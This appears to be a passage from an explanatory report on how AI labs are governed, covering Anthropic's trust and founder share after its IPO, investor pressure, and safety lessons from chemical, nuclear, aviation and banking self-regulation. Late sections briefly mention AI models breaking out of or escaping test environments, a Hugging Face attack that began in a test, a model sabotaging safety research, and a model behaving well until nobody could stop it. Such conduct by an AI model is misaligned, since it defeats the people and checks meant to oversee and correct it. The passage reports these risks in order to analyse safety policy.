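Suppose the trustees want to stop a release and the founders want to go ahead. The trustees can't order the stop or dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace three directors with people who agree with them, but the founders can count on three others. The remaining director has the deciding vote, and the trustees can't replace that person without the committee's consent.

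The founders could also try to abolish the trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, warned in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Every founder would have to agree to abolish the trust, so any one of them could block it.

Outsiders can't check all of these arrangements. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reported that before the share sale, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust's agreement, which isn't public. Anthropic has said that the company and groups of shareholders with large, long-held stakes can enforce that agreement. OpenAI's foundation, as a charity, also has to answer to public officials.

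The founders' share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first confidential draft had no such share and left control with the trust. The new share mostly takes power from investors, but it also gives the founders secure votes of their own if they ever fall out with the trustees.

This control should last a long time, since it begins to lapse only when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. According to the Los Angeles Times, it would end about three years after that. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, and the trust would have the most influence over the board. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

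### What Anthropic's new shareholders can demand

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million of them. Hindustan Times reported that the company received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock privately to six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The market valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. Nine days later its value was nearer $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Part of that drop may come from a change in which shares were counted. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, but $1.5 trillion including stock it has promised to employees and others.

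Anthropic's public shareholders get one vote per share, but together they can never hold more than 49.9% of the ordinary vote. They can't force a change of strategy or choose most of the board. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) notes that the founders could decide a vote on selling the company. Anthropic has told shareholders not to expect dividends in the foreseeable future.

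Shareholders can sell if they don't like what the company tells them. They also have a right to regular financial reports and can sue over false statements. Gadinis told La Nación that this openness could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure, because many more people will be asking questions.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no separate legal protection of this kind. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to the management of Alphabet. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

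Mark Zuckerberg likewise controls Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, long before it joined SpaceX. That fits the prediction that companies can easily abandon such structures, although nobody has shown that investors made xAI do it.

Ordinary investors therefore can't outvote the people in charge at any of the five labs. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the other three by giving a formal say to somebody besides the founders and investors.

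Limiting investors' power can also make a company less safe. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company pushed back, and Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. Founder control also leaves little say to large funds, which have a reason to want safety because they would lose money on their other holdings in a catastrophe.

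Meta plans to issue non-voting shares, which would help preserve Zuckerberg's control. A shareholder has challenged the plan in a Delaware court, according to Legal 500.

### Pressure that needs no votes

A lab that needs new capital has to satisfy the people who can provide it. If OpenAI kept losing money at its third-quarter rate, its money would last about three years, and its computing contracts will probably shorten that. A new investor can bargain for changes without winning a vote, as SoftBank did with its terms in 2025.

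A lower share price makes new capital more expensive. Anthropic would need to issue about 602 million shares to raise $50 billion at $83 each, and twice as many if the price halved. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes either way, but existing shareholders' portion of the profits would shrink more at the lower price. Tallarita told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will move and investors will have reason to press the company.

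A fall in the share price directly reduces employees' wealth. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. A 10% drop would cut the average holding by $4.4 million on paper. Most employees will own far less than the average, and some have pledged part of their shares to charity. But OpenAI's board lost in 2023 largely because the staff, who also had money at stake, sided against it.

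Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to extend the delay in training its next model, when many of the people who make or carry out that decision still can't sell most of their shares. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders have to keep some of their stock for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027. The founders and the largest holders may have to wait up to a year.

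Employees care about more than money, and many joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. They could leave if it became reckless, and a lab can't easily replace its best researchers. A threat to quit, like the one that saved Altman's job, could in other circumstances stop a dangerous release.

### Would the founders use their freedom?

Dario Amodei defends the share sale by saying it put Anthropic "in a stronger financial position" and so "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing." With more than $200 billion in hand and a majority of the votes, he and the other founders could get through a bad year without asking anyone for money or permission. They have also pledged 80% of their personal stakes to charity. Anthropic says it has already passed up image and video generation, which it considers commercially attractive, to put computing power toward "research and safety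 priorities". It lost some customers by doing so, though some of the computing power may have gone to building more capable models.

The charitable pledge weakens the profit motive less than it may seem. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion in late November, so a founder who kept a fifth of it would still have at least $4 billion. A founder who expects to do a lot of good with the other $16 billion also has an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

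Founders face pressure from rival labs regardless of who owns the shares. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's core plan in its prospectus was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. No investor had to force that plan on the founders. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November, Altman called the competition among labs a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing". OpenAI's foundation can stop the company from releasing a model, but has no power over releases by Anthropic or Google.

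Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model for several months, but he added that they agreed "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack." Alphabet and Meta also have founders with majority control, yet both weakened their promises to pause.

Anthropic's structure is therefore most useful when the founders want to slow down and investors object, because the investors can do little except sell their shares or refuse to invest more. It offers much less protection if the founders want to speed up. The trustees would then have to persuade a director they can't remove on their own, and hope that at least one founder refused to help abolish the trust.

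## What has made safety profitable in other industries, and would it work for AI?

A lab's directors can slow their own company down, but not its rivals. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when one company's accident could ruin the others' reputations. Both industries tried to regulate themselves, with very different results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

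In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association made a program called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The program included more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled none of them for falling short.

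King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's weighted total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

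The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and they improved more slowly afterward. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than they had before the program.

This doesn't prove that membership made companies worse, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But none of the tests showed members improving faster because of the program. King and Lenox suspected that membership acted as a "smoke screen", because a dirty company that joined looked much like a clean one and so faced less pressure to improve.

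Critics had long blamed the lack of outside checks. In 1992 campaigners called 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about 10% answered all nine. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), the association required every member to pass an outside audit every three years from 2005.

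The audits seem to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. One likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management practices, not its results, so a plant could pass while still polluting heavily.

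The 2014 paper also cites earlier research finding that members had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001, even though they polluted more. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If those results are right, the voluntary program helped most where companies already had a selfish reason to act.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

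In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By December, US utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

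At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, most of them on loan from the industry, spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

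Chemical executives also put pressure on each other under Responsible Care, but INPO's grades had the backing of the utilities' shared insurer, which charged the best-graded plants less. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or arrange an equivalent check. A utility that INPO suspended would therefore have had trouble getting insurance, though INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) noted that INPO had never needed to suspend one.

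INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. When the owner did too little to fix them, the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

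Finally, utilities had good reason to care about each other's plants, because an accident at one could close them all. They also had little reason to hide things from each other, because government regulation limited competition among them.

Safety turned out to be profitable as well, because much of the work that made an accident less likely also kept the plant running. In the early 1980s, a typical US nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, or about 44% more from the same reactor, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns at all. An INPO executive said in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

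It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with outsiders the way King and Lenox did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

New competitors may now weaken the arrangement. Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in the government's pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier program by April 2026. The regulator was also planning fewer inspections, which its chair justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The older utilities built that culture, but an accident at a start-up that never joined the INPO program could close their plants.

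### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing cut corners on safety even though an aircraft maker has about as strong a commercial reason to be safe as any company, since airlines can't sell tickets for a plane that passengers are afraid to board.

In 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling plane. Boeing was in danger of losing major customers, and in 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because developing a new plane would have taken years longer. The larger engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on the reading of a single sensor. It also did not mention the software in the pilots' manuals. Airlines wanted to avoid paying for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed any.

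The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the plane, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the work. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world, and it stayed grounded for 20 months in the United States. Boeing's direct costs were roughly $20 billion.

Suppose avoiding simulator training was worth $200 million to Boeing. The shortcut would look profitable to any manager who thought the chance of a disaster costing $20 billion was below 1%. So even an enormous penalty won't deter people who believe an accident is almost impossible. The airlines didn't correct Boeing's mistake either, because they wanted the savings and couldn't see the risk.

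### Four conditions and how well AI meets them

Safety pays most reliably when people can see the harm and trace it to a company, independent inspectors check the work, the expected penalty exceeds the gain from skimping on safety, and the rules apply to every competitor.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear power under INPO | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, traceable harm | Explosions yes, pollution only through official data | Yes | Yes, but only after the crashes |
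| Independent inspection | None at first, later of management practices | Yes, by other utilities and a regulator | Weak, since Boeing's staff did much of it |
| Penalty larger than the gain | No | Yes | Yes in hindsight, but the risk looked tiny |
| Rules for every competitor | No, members only | Yes, until the start-ups | Yes, but the regulator relied on the company |

Outsiders can see only part of the harm that AI companies cause. Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked. If somebody made a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, investigators might never learn which chatbot it was. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care program because the law requires chemical plants to report their emissions. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of them for now. A standard count of how often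 agents escape their test environments per million hours of operation would let outsiders compare the labs.

Inspection of AI labs has begun on a small scale. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. METR has also worked inside Anthropic. But lending each other inspectors would be much harder for labs than it is for utilities, because an engineer spending two weeks at a rival could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. INPO also keeps good inspectors by matching the industry's pay, which would be harder in AI. Its entire 2010 budget was $99 million, about the value of the shares held by two average Anthropic employees.

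The penalties for frontier labs are also weaker. A nuclear operator that loses its license or insurance has to close a very expensive plant. A frontier lab needs neither a federal license nor insurance to train a model in the United States. It mainly risks its reputation, which matters less as a decisive capability gets closer.

Frontier labs are few and share a reputation, which should make it easier to bind them all to the same rules. But a lab gains customers and time when a rival pauses, whereas a utility gained little when another utility's reactor shut down. The labs' closest thing to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which companies share safety information. Its members in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not xAI, and it isn't backed by a regulator that could close a lab.

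Banking shows how self-assessment can fail without enforcement. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a *regulatory market*, in which the government would set safety targets and license independent private companies to enforce them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better ways of detecting danger. The regulators could fine a lab or revoke its license.

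*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay the regulators who inspect AI companies. In the model, a regulator chooses whether to invest in good inspections, and the companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be. A company caught cutting corners has to move more slowly than a careful one, so cutting corners no longer helps it win the race.

A regulator paid only a bounty for each unsafe company it catches would lose money if it deterred every violation. Suppose a thorough inspection costs the regulator $3 million. If its reputation deters every lab from cutting corners, it earns no bounties and loses the $3 million. It does better by not inspecting properly, and then the labs can cut corners again.

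Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. If the payment is $5 million, a thorough regulator makes $2 million after costs, while a lazy one keeps all $5 million unless the government discovers what it missed. In this example, thorough work is more profitable only if the government would discover a missed danger more than 60% of the time.

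Overseeing private regulators would be hard for a government that wanted them partly because it couldn't keep up with the labs itself. It would have to identify lax regulators before a catastrophe exposed them. It could recheck a random sample of their inspections, but it would need its own experts and access to the models.

The model also assigns each company a regulator. If companies chose their own, regulators might compete to be lenient, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared. And a regulatory market holds back useful work if the danger is low and safety precautions slow companies down a lot. Bova and colleagues still found that such a market balanced the two risks better than direct regulation when nobody knew how large the danger was.

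### Rewards and penalties between labs

Labs could also discipline each other by refusing to work with a careless rival or reporting it to the authorities, and by sharing staff or knowledge with a careful one. In the race model by Han and colleagues, a company can punish a rival by slowing its progress or reward it by speeding its progress up, but doing either slows the company's own progress somewhat.

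In the short race described earlier, when the risk of a setback was between 33% and 78%, carelessness won even though it left the companies worse off. Han and colleagues found that penalties could solve this problem, even if they slowed the punisher as much as the target. Careful companies then prevail whenever the risk exceeds 33%, provided they are willing to bring both themselves and their careless rivals to a standstill.

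Rewards are weaker, and help only if they speed up the receiver more than they slow the giver. By the paper's formula, if each careful company gives up half its normal speed to add twice that amount to the other's speed, careful companies prevail when the risk is above 67%, instead of 78%.

But rewards are the safer policy when nobody knows the risk. When the risk is below 33%, the companies in the model are better off moving fast, which effective penalties prevent and rewards allow. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards while the risk is unclear and strong penalties once it is clearly high.

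Both incentives work only if a company can see whether its rival was careful in the last round, which real labs often can't do. A setback in this model also hurts only the company that caused it. If a disaster harmed everybody, society would want companies to be careful at risks far below 33%, so the model's percentages shouldn't guide policy. A lab could also use "punishment" as an excuse for sabotaging a competitor.

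### A broker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme that needs no government enforcement. A trusted broker would help labs share computing power, data and discoveries, and charge them a fee for each deal. Cooperation makes both labs more valuable, but it also brings powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. The fee is therefore a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to other people. The broker would spend the money on alignment research.

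Kapelko sets the fee at

fee = *D* × λe^(−λτ) × 2(*k* − 1)/μ

*D* is the damage from a disaster, and *k* is the factor by which the deal multiplies the labs' value. The labs' values grow at rate μ. Safety researchers have τ years before launch and learn at rate λ, so the chance of a disaster is e^(−λτ).

Suppose two labs are each worth $1 trillion and growing by 50% a year, λ is 1 and the launch is two years away, so the risk is 13.5%. A deal that makes both labs 1% more valuable gains them $20 billion. By the formula, it also brings the launch forward by about two weeks and raises the risk by roughly half a percentage point. If a disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, the fee is $5.4 billion and the labs should accept. If it would cause $10 trillion, the fee is $54 billion and they will refuse.

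With these numbers, the labs stop signing deals once the possible damage exceeds about $3.7 trillion. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to far exceed any reasonable fee, but a voluntary tax seems least likely to work for the largest disasters. A broker could charge less to keep the labs interested, but it would then speed up the race without covering the harm.

The scheme also depends on which research the fund pays for. OpenAI's InstructGPT work improved both the model's behavior and its usefulness, and Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded research speeds up AI in this way, adding more deals can't make the scheme work. The proposed solution is to fund only projects whose results aren't closely correlated with a model's scores on general tests of ability, but someone would have to predict that before the research began.

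### Safety cooperation and competition law

Any of these arrangements among labs could conflict with competition law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, divide up a market or fix prices. An agreement to delay dangerous models is an agreement to produce less, at least for a while. King and Lenox noted that the same laws often limit an industry's power to punish its own members, which is partly why Responsible Care had so few penalties.

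Felstead argues that fear of an investigation may deter labs from cooperating even when a court would allow it. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. Felstead proposes that the government issue such guidance, and that Congress consider protections modeled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. These could cover testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, or pausing together at an agreed threshold.

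Legal protection would remove one risk of cooperating, but it wouldn't give a lab that is ahead any new reason to stop. Labs could also abuse it. Suppose the leading labs agree to hold back their next models for three months, citing a safety concern. They save money on computing, their existing products face no new competition, and customers pay more for older technology. An outsider would struggle to tell this from a sincere pause.

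The excuse would be harder to use if the labs had published a threshold in advance and an independent evaluator confirmed that a model had crossed it. Limiting the exemption to cooperation on safety, not prices or customers, would also help. A law requiring every lab to pause at the same threshold would largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

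### Learning before the first catastrophe

Most of these safety systems followed a disaster. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. Then the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Within 54 days the Navy had set up a strict system of inspection and certification, and by 2011 it had lost no submarines certified under that system. Even a small AI disaster might lead to similar reforms, but a large enough one could leave nobody able to make them.

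A period without disasters also doesn't show that the danger is low. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is still about 90%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 99%. A lab with a clean record could sincerely believe its risk is 0.1% when it is really 1%, much as Boeing's managers could believe their plane was safe.

Lawsuits are a poor deterrent to a catastrophe of this size, so a regulator has to be able to stop a company before it happens. The oil spill commission pointed out that nobody may build a reactor or drill offshore without federal approval, and suggested that the government make membership in a safety institute a condition of drilling. Congress could set similar conditions for AI, but they would have to cover training and testing as well as release, because the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

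Learning from near misses is the best available substitute for learning from a catastrophe. Three Mile Island was something of a near miss, since it released little radiation, but it still led the utilities to create INPO. Nuclear operators also treat each emergency shutdown as a warning, and INPO passes the lessons on to every plant without naming the one where it happened. AI labs could do the same when a model escapes its test environment. Keeping companies' names private would make them more willing to report, but it would also stop customers and the public from avoiding the careless ones.

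People can also learn too narrow a lesson. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the US government and the oil companies made tankers safer, but they did too little about the risks of deepwater drilling, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Labs that respond to the Hugging Face attack by isolating their test environments could likewise remain unprepared for a model that sabotages safety research or helps someone make a weapon.

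A model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would produce no near misses. Labs and regulators would have to act on experiments with weaker models and on arguments about what a stronger one might do. Chemical companies and nuclear operators had much more certain evidence and still acted only after an accident.
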